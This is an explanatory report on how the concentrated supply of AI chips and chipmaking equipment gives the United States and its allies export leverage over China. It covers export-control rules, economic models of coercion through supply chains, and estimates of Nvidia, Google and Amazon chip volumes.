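# How concentrated supply of AI chips and chipmaking equipment gives the United States and its allies export leverage

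## How AI chips are made, who supplies them and what export controls can reach

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the calculations that AI systems run on. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Huawei in China sells the Ascend line. American firms design most of the world's AI chips, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and those factories depend on machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese companies. The American, Taiwanese, Dutch and Japanese governments license exports, so they can allow a sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Since October 2022 the United States has used this power to limit the computing capacity ("compute" for short) that China can buy or build for AI, and it has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking machines to China.

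The American Action Forum, a Washington research group, draws a common conclusion in *Beyond Chips*: the United States and a few close allies hold so much of the world's compute and chipmaking equipment that their governments have an opportunity to influence who gets the inputs that advanced AI needs. Many people in Washington go further and hold that these governments can shape the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The Forum is more cautious and expects controls to slow China's progress, not stop it. Judging either view requires knowing where in the production chain a government can refuse an export, and what power it keeps over goods that have already left.

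### From design software to data centre

Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits of the H200, a data-centre GPU, with specialised design software that comes mainly from three companies: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned business with roots in Oregon. The US government therefore matters most at this step. Its December 2024 controls covered three types of software for developing or producing chips, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department office that writes and administers US export rules, also clarified its controls on software keys, the codes that let a customer run such software.

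Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names two, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 chips. Taiwan's government can block their export, and the United States claims the same power because TSMC's production lines contain American machines.

Washington has also placed legal obligations on foundries, because a foundry sees a design and an order but may not know who will end up with the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless the designer has approved or authorised status, or they can overcome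 the presumption in some other way. A further rule narrowed those other ways in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rules can affect designers in friendly countries too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) pointed out that Israeli firms cannot qualify as "authorised" and face immediate disruption unless they already hold "approved" status.

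An AI processor is of little use without fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked vertically and placed close enough to the processor to supply data at full speed. Nvidia buys HBM from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and from the American company Micron. The South Korean government can block exports by SK Hynix and Samsung, and the US government can block Micron's. Since December 2024, the US government has also claimed authority over exports of much of the HBM the Korean companies make.

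Packaging joins the processor and its memory stacks. Nvidia uses a TSMC technology called CoWoS, which places them side by side on a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring. The exporting government is again Taiwan's. Contract manufacturers then assemble and test the product. Nvidia lists Hon Hai and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet, which does most of its manufacturing in Thailand. Server makers and cloud companies then install the product in data centres. A chip is still controlled when it is inside a server, because the American rules of October 2022 covered computers that contain such chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

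An export licence can even change the route chips take to the buyer. In February 2026 Nvidia received permission to ship small numbers of H200s to particular Chinese customers, on condition that every chip first be inspected in the United States. Importing the chips for inspection made them subject to a 25% tariff.

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its buyer. Most of those crossings give nobody leverage, because the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. The exceptions are chokepoints, steps that only a few suppliers control and that buyers cannot soon replace.

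### What the machines do

Several of those chokepoints are in the equipment that foundries and memory makers buy. A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it repeats some version of the same steps: lay down a film of material, print a pattern over it, cut away what the pattern leaves exposed, clean the wafer and check the result. The leading makers of machines for these steps, known as the "Big Five", are ASML of the Netherlands; Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States; and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

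| Equipment | What it does | Main Big Five makers | Governments that license them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating | ASML | Netherlands |
| Deposition | Lays thin films of material on the wafer | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Etching | Removes material where the pattern leaves it exposed | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | United States, Japan |
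| Cleaning | Takes off particles and chemical residue between steps | Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | Japan, United States |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks dimensions | KLA, with Applied Materials and ASML in parts of the field | United States, Netherlands |

Lithography is the hardest of these to replace. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects a shrunken image of a patterned plate onto the wafer, and shorter wavelengths of light can print finer lines. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and a film of water under the lens to sharpen the image. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML sells them. A fab without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing one layer several times on a DUV machine, though this takes longer and tends to lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. SMIC,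 China's largest foundry, makes chips of the 7-nanometre generation this way. According to *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, from Tom's Hardware, SMIC relies on scanners of the class of ASML's NXT:2000i and Nikon's NSR-S631E. Nikon is Japanese and is not one of the Big Five, so if the Netherlands blocked sales of immersion DUV machines, China could still buy them from Nikon unless Japan blocked sales too.

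*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), ranked lithography as the main chokepoint in China's AI chip supply, followed by deposition, etching and process control (inspection and measurement). One government can block sales of EUV lithography machines by itself, but if the United States refuses to sell etching or deposition tools, the customer can turn to Tokyo Electron. The refusal therefore works only if Japan joins it or Washington finds a way to restrict the Japanese company's sales.

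### The legal means

Export controls work mainly through licences. The Commerce Department keeps a list of goods, software and technology, and a company must apply for a licence before sending a listed item to certain destinations. Officials consider where the item is going, who will use it and for what. The list covers AI chips according to their performance, measured by total processing power, processing power relative to size, and the speed of connections and memory. Officials can still approve the sale of a chip that needs a licence, sometimes with conditions. They may start from a presumption of denial or judge each application on its merits.

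The Entity List names companies, institutions and people whom the US government regards as acting against its security or foreign policy interests, and exporters need a licence to supply them. Huawei has been on it since 2019, SMIC since 2020 and the memory maker YMTC since 2022. CSIS describes two further controls, which cover cases that lists of goods and names miss. An end-use control requires a licence for otherwise unrestricted items if they will help to produce advanced chips in China. The "US persons" rule requires American companies and citizens to get a licence before supporting such production, even where no American goods are involved.

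A Taiwanese foundry that sells a Taiwanese chip exports nothing from the United States, so ordinary controls on US exports don't cover the sale. The foreign direct product rule can cover it. The rule extends the licence requirement to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The goods need not contain anything American, as Torres Trade Law noted in *New Rules Further Restrict China’s Access to Semiconductor Technology*.

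The version of the rule for companies on the Entity List can cover a sale between two foreign firms before the listed company has handled any of the goods. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a foreign wafer maker that ships wafers to another foreign firm, which turns them into finished chips. The wafers need an American licence if they were made with American equipment of the specified kinds and the wafer maker knows that one of the designated companies is a party to the deal for the finished chips. When Washington applied a rule of this kind to Huawei in 2020, ArentFox Schiff's *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei* predicted that foreign chipmakers would have to choose between American equipment and Huawei's business.

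In December 2024 the Bureau applied the same kind of rule to chipmaking machines. Foreign-made equipment for certain destinations now falls under US control if it contains any American-origin chip. CSIS reads the rule as counting a chip as American if it was made with American machines, which covers effectively every chip in the world. On paper, the rule therefore covers nearly any modern tool bound for those destinations. Washington cannot stop a shipment at a Dutch port, but it can fine the foreign company, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. How effective those threats are depends on how much the company needs American parts, software and customers.

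Alternatively, the ally can refuse the export under its own licensing law. The Netherlands and Japan both added chipmaking tools to their national control lists in 2023. CSIS finds that allied governments can generally restrict exports this way, but none has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

### What a refusal can reach

New machines are the simplest to control. American toolmakers need a US licence to export them, and the December 2024 rules alone added 24 types of equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments decide first on exports by ASML and Tokyo Electron, respectively, with the US foreign direct product rule as a backstop. Refusing a licence limits new deliveries (the flow) but does not affect the machines and chips already in place (the stock).

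Parts and servicing give a government some hold over chipmaking tools already installed. Scanners and etching tools need constant attention, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron who work full time in customers' fabs, calibrating machines and swapping parts. DUV scanners use up their lasers, and the replacements usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. American toolmakers are barred from servicing advanced Chinese fabs, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors are still allowed to, even on machines they can no longer sell there. Some experts cited in the article think the tools would stop working within a year without this help, but the article presents this as doubtful because most of the engineers are Chinese and could stay on under another employer.

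Congress was close to changing the rules in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that the Match Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, was on its way into the annual defence bill in a softened form. This version would require foreign toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines but would not impose an outright ban.

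Export controls on finished chips reach widely and depend on both the destination and who owns the buyer. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 the United States required licences for advanced GPUs going to about 40 countries, and for those going anywhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The ownership test is meant to stop a Chinese company from ordering through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. The new rule extended the licence requirement to Singapore itself, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

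For years, remote use was the widest gap in the controls. A Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China. The Bureau had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions one partial limit, a licence requirement for chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that would take more than half of a data centre's compute.

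The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes much further. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or the other embargoed countries. This is the Bureau's measure of a chip's computing power, summed across chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. The rule adds up data centres that share workloads, so splitting the work among sites does not avoid the threshold.

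It also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts to rent restricted amounts of compute to a Chinese company, the Bureau treats the change of use as a "transfer" that needs authorisation, even though the hardware has not moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the extension from shipments to remote computing new regulatory ground. It is uncertain whether the law supports it. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had urged Congress to pass a bill granting authority over remote access, which had not become law. The request suggests that officials doubted they already had that authority. The sanction is the familiar one of restricting future chip supplies, which an operator risks if it already serves such customers and fails to obtain a licence within 90 days. The Bureau's control over chips already abroad therefore depends largely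 on operators needing to buy more.

### Denying a capability and bargaining over behaviour

Export leverage is a government's ability to change what another country can do, or chooses to do, by granting or withholding exports. Changing what a country can do requires different policies from changing what it chooses to do.

Denial is meant to limit another country's capability. The supplier government withholds chips or machines so that the country has less compute, gets it later or pays more for it. Most official American statements since 2022 describe export controls in these terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its 2023 rules as restricting China's ability both to purchase advanced computing chips and to manufacture advanced chips of military importance, and in its December 2024 rule it wrote of impairing China's capability to produce them. Denial can succeed without any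 concession from Beijing, but it fails if China smuggles the goods, rents them or learns to make them.

A supplier bargains by offering access, or threatening to end it, to change the other side's conduct. The November 2026 rule partly does this in its treatment of third countries. A data centre in Malaysia that wants American chips must now be able to show who its customers are and who owns them, and the Commerce Department has warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. A complete cut-off would be a failure of bargaining, because the supplier would have nothing left to withdraw.

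In August 2025 US officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. The tariff on H200s bound for China would also raise money. Licence conditions like these may enrich the US Treasury at Nvidia's expense, but they don't require the Chinese government to do anything.

The two aims also conflict. A threat to withhold chips has bargaining value only if the supplier might sell them, and each sale adds to the capability that denial is meant to limit. For the same reason, a ban that no president can lift helps denial but weakens bargaining. This was part of the argument over the December 2026 defence bill, which was to include the AI Overwatch Act and its ban of at least 18 months on selling chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*,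 an opinion article in The Business Times, welcomed or at least expected a statute that would stop later presidents from offering to relax the controls in negotiations.

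## When a large market share gives a government power: the theory

A large share of a market gives a government power over foreign buyers only if they would struggle to replace what its companies sell. The economist Albert Hirschman made the classic case for trade as a source of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Later writers have worked out which positions in a supply chain give a government this power and how much a buyer loses when a supplier withdraws. Their results explain why a 90% market share can give a government much more power than an 80% share, and why even a 90% share sometimes gives it little.

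### Dependence and hubs

Hirschman started from the fact that two countries rarely need their trade with each other equally. A small country may depend on a large neighbour for most of its imports and exports, while the neighbour hardly needs the trade. If trade stopped, the small country would suffer far more, so it has reason to avoid offending the neighbour. Hirschman discussed Nazi Germany's trade with Eastern Europe at length, but he thought such dependence could also arise without anyone planning it, through ordinary trade between a rich country and a poor one.

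Hirschman concluded that small countries should spread their trade among many partners, and he designed a measure of how concentrated trade is. Its modern form, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares. A country that buys everything from one supplier scores 1, and a country that buys equally from ten scores 0.1. The index can mislead, though, because ten equal suppliers score 0.1 even if nine belong to the same alliance and would stop selling on the same day.

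In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied the networks that carry money, data and goods, rather than just relations between pairs of countries. They argue that these networks tend to grow around a few hubs because new members join where most others already are, large operators have lower costs, and central firms learn from handling the most business. Leaving is difficult because a rival has to persuade many users to move together. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

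A government with authority over a hub also needs the laws and offices to use it. SWIFT, the service through which banks send each other payment instructions, served some 11,000 institutions by 2016. Its headquarters are near Brussels, yet the European Union could use it against other countries only when all the member states agreed on sanctions, and then under American prodding. The United States had strong laws and a Treasury office that enforced sanctions. Chipmaking equipment is similar, in that ASML is Dutch but American laws have the longest reach.

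The argument fails where many sellers compete. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which buyers can get from so many places that there is no single point of supply to control. Their case studies cover banking and the internet, and they mention supply chains only in passing, so their evidence does not show how far the argument holds for chips. One difference is that a bank cut off from SWIFT loses the service at once, whereas a fab that cannot buy a new scanner still has its old ones.

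*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That definition fits bargaining better than denial, but both aims depend on how much the buyer loses. Economists have been more exact about that loss.

### How much the buyer loses

The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger define power as the ability to make a foreign government or firm do something it would otherwise not want to do. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), they model a dominant country, or "hegemon", that threatens to stop supplying anyone who refuses its demands. The target will comply only if meeting the demands would harm it less than losing access, so the harm from losing access limits how much the hegemon can demand.

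The same economists measure the loss in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026). Consider a buyer that gets similar inputs from several suppliers, none of them a perfect replacement for the others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the buyer switches. With σ = 3, a supplier that raises its price by 1% relative to the others sees its sales to this buyer fall by about 3% relative to theirs. If σ is the same for every pair of suppliers, the lowest cost of getting one unit of the combined input is

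P = (a₁p₁^(1−σ) + a₂p₂^(1−σ) + …)^(1/(1−σ))

where each p is a supplier's price and each a reflects how useful its product is. P is the buyer's effective price. Each supplier has one term in the sum, and its share of the buyer's spending equals that term divided by the whole sum. When suppliers with a combined share s withdraw, a fraction 1−s of the sum remains, and the effective price rises by the factor

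(1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1))

With σ = 3 and a 90% share, the factor is the square root of ten, or about 3.2. The buyer needs 3.2 times as much money to get the same use from its purchases, or gets about a third as much use for the same money. The buyer is worse off even though no remaining supplier has raised its price, because the remaining products suit it less well.

| Share of purchases withdrawn | σ = 1.78 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
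|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 19 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 99% | about 370 | 10 | 2.5 |

Clayton and colleagues use σ = 6 for goods in general and 1.78 for financial services. The middle column is an illustration, not an estimate for chips.

Suppliers' power rises faster than their market share because it depends on how much supply buyers can still get elsewhere. Raising the share from 80% to 90% halves that remaining supply, and raising it from 90% to 99% cuts it to a tenth. The percentage increase in the effective price from one more point of market share is about ten times as large at 90% as it is at zero. If the suppliers control the whole market, the effective price is infinite, because buyers could not get the missing goods at any price.

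A rise in an input's price hurts a buyer more when the input makes up a larger share of its costs. In the simplest version of the model, the fall in the logarithm of the buyer's profit is four times that share times the logarithm of the factor by which the price rises. The four comes from an assumption about returns to scale. Suppose that the input makes up 5% of costs, the buyer has no source at home and σ is 3. The buyer's profit falls by about a fifth if suppliers with 90% of the market withdraw, and by about 15% if suppliers with 80% do. Those losses are also the most that the suppliers could demand for staying.

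Domestic production limits the damage from losing foreign suppliers. Clayton and colleagues apply the price formula to a country's foreign suppliers, then let the buyer switch to domestic ones, with a separate elasticity for that switch. If domestic firms already supply a fifth of purchases and this elasticity is 3, a complete foreign withdrawal multiplies the effective price by 2.2 instead of making it infinite. Other things equal, the model therefore gives a hegemon less power over a large country that makes many of its own goods.

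All of these numbers depend on the doubtful assumption that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as the buyer wants at unchanged prices. If suppliers with 90% of the market withdraw and the buyer's budget stays the same, the others must sell the buyer ten times as much as before. Clayton and colleagues justify the assumption by treating each target as too small to move world prices. But China is a very large buyer of chips and chipmaking machines, and no maker of scanners or high-bandwidth memory can increase its output tenfold in a year. The formula therefore probably underestimates the loss from a sudden cut-off of chip technology. It is meant for the medium run, when buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases but the available suppliers have not changed. Over a longer period it may overestimate the loss, because new suppliers appear.

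### What a supplier needs

Four conditions for leverage follow from this work. The buyer must have no near substitute, the suppliers must act together, the buyer must need new deliveries or servicing, and substitutes must take long enough to arrive. If any of these conditions fails completely, a high market share gives little leverage.

A near substitute makes σ large. If two suppliers' products were practically the same, one might hold 95% of the market just because it was slightly cheaper, but the buyer could switch to the other at little cost as long as that supplier could expand production. Even slower chips can be substitutes for some purposes if the buyer can afford more of them and the electricity to run them. Judging how close China's own chips and machines come to being substitutes requires evidence from factories, because market shares don't measure it.

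Substitution between suppliers of one input also differs from substitution between steps in a chain. A fab can sometimes replace one company's etching tool with another's, but it can't replace lithography with etching. Clayton and colleagues point out that if the elasticity of substitution is close to 1, controlling even a small part of a bundle can be as good as controlling all of it, because the buyer can't produce without that part. Steps in chipmaking are, if anything, less interchangeable than an elasticity of 1 implies.

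An estimate of the allied share of the whole semiconductor industry is therefore a poor guide to leverage unless it also identifies the step that is hardest to replace. Imagine a chip that needs five inputs in fixed proportions, each accounting for a fifth of its cost. In one case, allied suppliers hold 60% of every input. In the other, they hold 50% of four inputs and 99% of the fifth. The average is about 60% in both cases. With σ = 3 within each input, a joint withdrawal multiplies the cost of the chip by 1.6 in the first case and 3.1 in the second. If the allies hold all of the fifth input, the buyer can't make the chip at any price.

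When two countries withdraw supply together, a buyer's effective price can rise by far more than the sum of the increases each would cause alone. Suppose that country A's firms supply 60% of a buyer's machines, country B's supply 30% and others supply 10%, again with σ = 3. The buyer's effective price rises by 58% if only A withdraws, by 20% if only B withdraws and by 216% if both do. For etching and deposition tools, where American and Japanese companies compete, the United States acting without Japan is in the position of country A withdrawing alone.

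B is also tempted to stay out. Once A's firms have left, B's share of the buyer's spending rises from 30% to 75%, and its own threat to leave becomes much more serious because its departure would now double the effective price. A defector can gain sales and influence from its partners' restraint, and even a small one can weaken the coalition substantially. With σ = 3, losing a supplier with 10% of the market cuts a coalition's share from 90% to 80% and the factor by which it can raise the effective price from 3.2 to 2.2, although that supplier could raise the price by only about 5% if it withdrew alone. Clayton and colleagues find that, in finance, an alternative provider with a 10% share would let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure from the American-led coalition.

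A hegemon can try to hold the coalition together with the same kind of threat it uses on buyers. Clayton and colleagues describe how the United States got European banks to stop financing Iran's trade with other countries, though the banks' own governments had not forbidden it. The banks complied because their American business was worth more than their Iranian business. The foreign direct product rule relies on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers making the same calculation about China, so as their Chinese sales grow, the United States has to threaten them with larger losses.

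The need for new deliveries matters because the threat in these models is to refuse future orders. Suppose a fab has 100 scanners and buys 20 a year. If the supplier refuses to sell for a year, the fab ends up with 100 scanners instead of 120, a manageable shortfall. If the supplier can also end servicing, it may put all 100 at risk. AI computing is more exposed to a refusal of new sales because the stock of chips has been growing fast. A company that planned to double its chips in a year will have half as many as it wanted if it gets no new ones.

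The last condition is that the supplier can keep imposing losses for as long as its goal requires. A supplier that can impose large losses for two years is in a strong position if it wants something within that time, but a weak one if it wants to hold a rival back for ten years. The high prices that hurt the buyer also reward anyone who can make a substitute. Clayton and colleagues leave it to later research to study how long building a substitute takes, so their formula measures the size of the loss but not how long it would last.

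### Threats, cut-offs and erosion

If a threat to cut off supply works, the supplier does not have to carry it out, because the target gives way and trade continues, perhaps with a fee or a political concession attached. For the threat to work, the target must believe both that the supplier will stop selling if the target refuses and that it will keep selling if the target complies. People tend to forget the second condition, but a government that expects to lose access whatever it does has no reason to concede.

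An actual cut-off hurts both sides. The supplier's companies lose revenue, and the target starts to adapt. The supplier can still offer to restore trade, but each factory the target builds in the meantime makes that offer worth less. This matters less for denial, where the aim is the target's loss itself. But denial can fail because a factor of 3.2 means that the buyer can still get the goods by paying more, and a government that regards AI as vital may decide to pay. The supplier can be sure of limiting the quantity only if it controls nearly all of the supply or the other sellers are short of capacity.

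Dependence does not necessarily produce political influence, even when the threat is credible. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) used bargaining theory to challenge Hirschman on this point. The less dependent side can use its advantage to get better commercial terms. If it also wants a political concession, it must give up some of those terms in exchange, and the trade makes sense only if the concession is worth more to it than it costs the other side. If a concession would cost Beijing the equivalent of $5 billion and Washington values it at $2 billion, they won't make that deal, however badly China needs the chips. Hirschman had already come to doubt, in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), that the influence was as great as his book had implied, though for other reasons.

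A buyer that already pays nearly what AI chips are worth to it has little to lose from a cut-off. High prices therefore reduce leverage, and so does any part of the American government's share of H20 revenue that Chinese customers end up paying. The 1988 article makes the same point about tariffs: a large state that sets them to extract as much as possible from its trading partners has no room left to use trade for political influence. The model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* likewise implies that a hegemon that wants power, and not just revenue, may do well to sell cheaply so that foreigners become dependent on it.

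Foreign governments can anticipate coercion, so they subsidise domestic suppliers or restrict purchases from the hegemon, because a buyer with an alternative supplier is harder to coerce. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off from the hegemon completely and relies on its own inferior alternative, which leaves them all worse off than they would be without coercion. The hegemon can avoid some of this by committing to limit its demands. It then gains less from each threat but keeps more countries dependent on it.

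Complete separation is an extreme result. The formula suggests that when a hegemon controls nearly all of the supply, even a small diversification removes a large part of its power. With σ = 3, a buyer facing suppliers who control 99% of an input can reduce the factor from 10 to 3.2 by moving 9% of its purchases to other suppliers. That gives China a strong reason to invest in the steps where foreign control is greatest, even if the first domestic products are poor. The formula does not show whether China can succeed, and finding other suppliers is much harder for EUV scanners than for cleaning tools.

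There is some evidence that targets respond by trying to reduce their dependence, though it doesn't show how quickly or how well they succeed. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers. Farrell and Newman wrote that this appeared to have made Beijing seriously reconsider China's reliance on foreign chipmakers. A threat alone can have the same effect. After Western governments talked of excluding Russia from SWIFT during the Ukraine crisis of 2014, Russia began looking for other ways to pay, long before anyone excluded its banks.

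While some theories expect leverage to erode, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, treats concentrated control of the inputs to a general-purpose technology as a lasting form of power that tends to entrench itself. Both views can be right. As long as a dominant supplier merely sells, its customers have little reason to pay for worse alternatives, and its profits fund its next generation of products. If it coerces its customers, they have a reason to pay for those alternatives, and the supplier keeps its lead only if it improves faster than they can catch up. None of these theories predicts how fast either will improve.

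### What only data can settle

The theory is most useful for identifying which facts matter, and the elasticity matters more than almost anything else. If σ is 3, raising the allied share of an input from 85% to 95% raises the factor from 2.6 to 4.5. But at a share of 90%, the factor is 1.6 if chips are as easy to replace as the average traded good and 19 if they are as hard to replace as financial services. Clayton and colleagues' estimates don't show which value is right for chips. They combine all goods and all services except finance into one group, so the chokepoints in chipmaking are averaged with the rest of that group. A single elasticity may also be the wrong description if China can easily replace most of a fab's tools but cannot replace a few of them at all.

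These models also leave out retaliation. Only the hegemon makes threats, and the research lists competition between several hegemons as future work. According to the same research, China may control large shares of the rare earths and other minerals that chipmakers need. If it does, the formula also applies to American and allied buyers, and the outcome depends on which side can bear its losses for longer.

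A target's response depends partly on its politics. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) criticises Farrell and Newman for explaining that response by the target's place in the network and leaving out what happens inside the country. The criticism matters for China, where officials, rather than the companies that lose access to Nvidia's chips, decide how to respond. A Chinese internet company might accept almost any condition in return for better chips, while its government may welcome the shortage because it guarantees Huawei a market.

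## Counting AI chips: shares by designer, owner and location

The American Action Forum, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that US firms accounted for 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia at 67%, Google at 18% and Amazon at 11%. In the models of Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, suppliers with such a large share could impose heavy losses on most buyers, so it matters what the 96% measures.

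The list groups AI chips by designer. Nvidia sells its chips and runs few of them itself, so a chip that a French cloud company bought from Nvidia counts toward Nvidia's 67%. Microsoft, Nvidia's largest customer, is missing from the list because it relies mainly on Nvidia's chips. The Forum nonetheless treats the list as a measure of the compute that American firms control.

Another chart of designers' shares gives Nvidia 65% and includes AMD, the American company that is Nvidia's main rival in selling AI chips to other firms. The two charts may cover different companies. If AMD has about 3% of the total, adding it to a list that left it out would lower Nvidia's share from 67% to 65%. The American total would stay at about 96%, because AMD is American too.

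Designers' shares matter for export leverage because a government can refuse a licence only for chips that its rules cover, and Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all subject to American rules. But a designer's share doesn't show who already has the chips, who uses them or how much a particular country depends on them.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

No public register of AI chips exists, and chip companies rarely disclose how many they sell. The main public estimates come from *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by the nonprofit research organisation Epoch AI. For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold from revenue, including for the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China.

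Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of revenue from AI compute in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. A few per cent came from software and cloud services, and the rest from hardware. Epoch splits the revenue among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors each quarter. It assigns about 13%, or some $13 billion, to the H20. Press reports put the chip's price in 2024 between $10,000 and $15,000. At a middle value of $12,200, that would be about 1.1 million H20s. Analysts cited by Reuters estimated about a million for 2024.

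The last step converts different chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch divides the peak number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. Eight-bit numbers are short and imprecise, but they are now widely used to run AI models and, at the major laboratories, to train them. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's figures imply that an H20 counts as about 0.15, which makes the 1.1 million H20s equivalent to roughly 160,000 H100s.

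A country's share of AI chip purchases can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by spending or by computing power. Epoch estimates that China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. At $25,000 each, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s. China's share of Nvidia's revenue in that period was therefore much larger than its share of the computing power Nvidia sold.

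In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed shipment figures that provide a check on the method. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package as separate GPUs. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

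The model therefore overestimates Hoppers by about 8% and underestimates Blackwells by about 15%. Its total chip count is only 2% too low, but its estimate of computing power is further off because each Blackwell is more powerful than a Hopper. If a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, roughly the ratio Epoch uses for a large data centre in Texas, the model gives 10.7 million H100-equivalents, 7% below the 11.5 million from Huang's figures. Epoch may have assumed too high a price for Blackwells, or assigned some of their revenue to Hoppers.

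A 7% error is small for this kind of estimate, but the test is not fully independent because Epoch had already adjusted its assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025, partly in response to Huang's disclosure. The Blackwell comparison is a harder test, and the model is less accurate on it.

Nvidia is also the easiest company to estimate. For Google, Epoch has to start with the revenue of Broadcom, the American company that arranges production of TPUs and sells them to Google. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was about $20 billion in 2025. Epoch attributes about 65% of that to custom processors, and about 90% of the processor revenue to Google, which gives roughly $12 billion. It then estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin to estimate its price. A chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 would sell for $2,500 at a gross margin of 60% and $2,000 at 50%, so a ten-point error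 in the margin changes the estimated number of chips by about a quarter.

Epoch first published an estimate of 2.5 million Amazon Trainium2 chips, based on evidence about data centres. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch adopted that figure. The change casts doubt on the 11% share given for Amazon in the Forum's list. Epoch treats about 1.5 Trainium2s as one H100, so 1.4 million are about 930,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of Epoch's world total of about 20 million. The earlier estimate would give about 8%, which would explain part of the difference if the AI Index used Epoch's early data. Lowering Amazon's share to 5% hardly affects the American total, which remains just under 96% because the other shares rise correspondingly.

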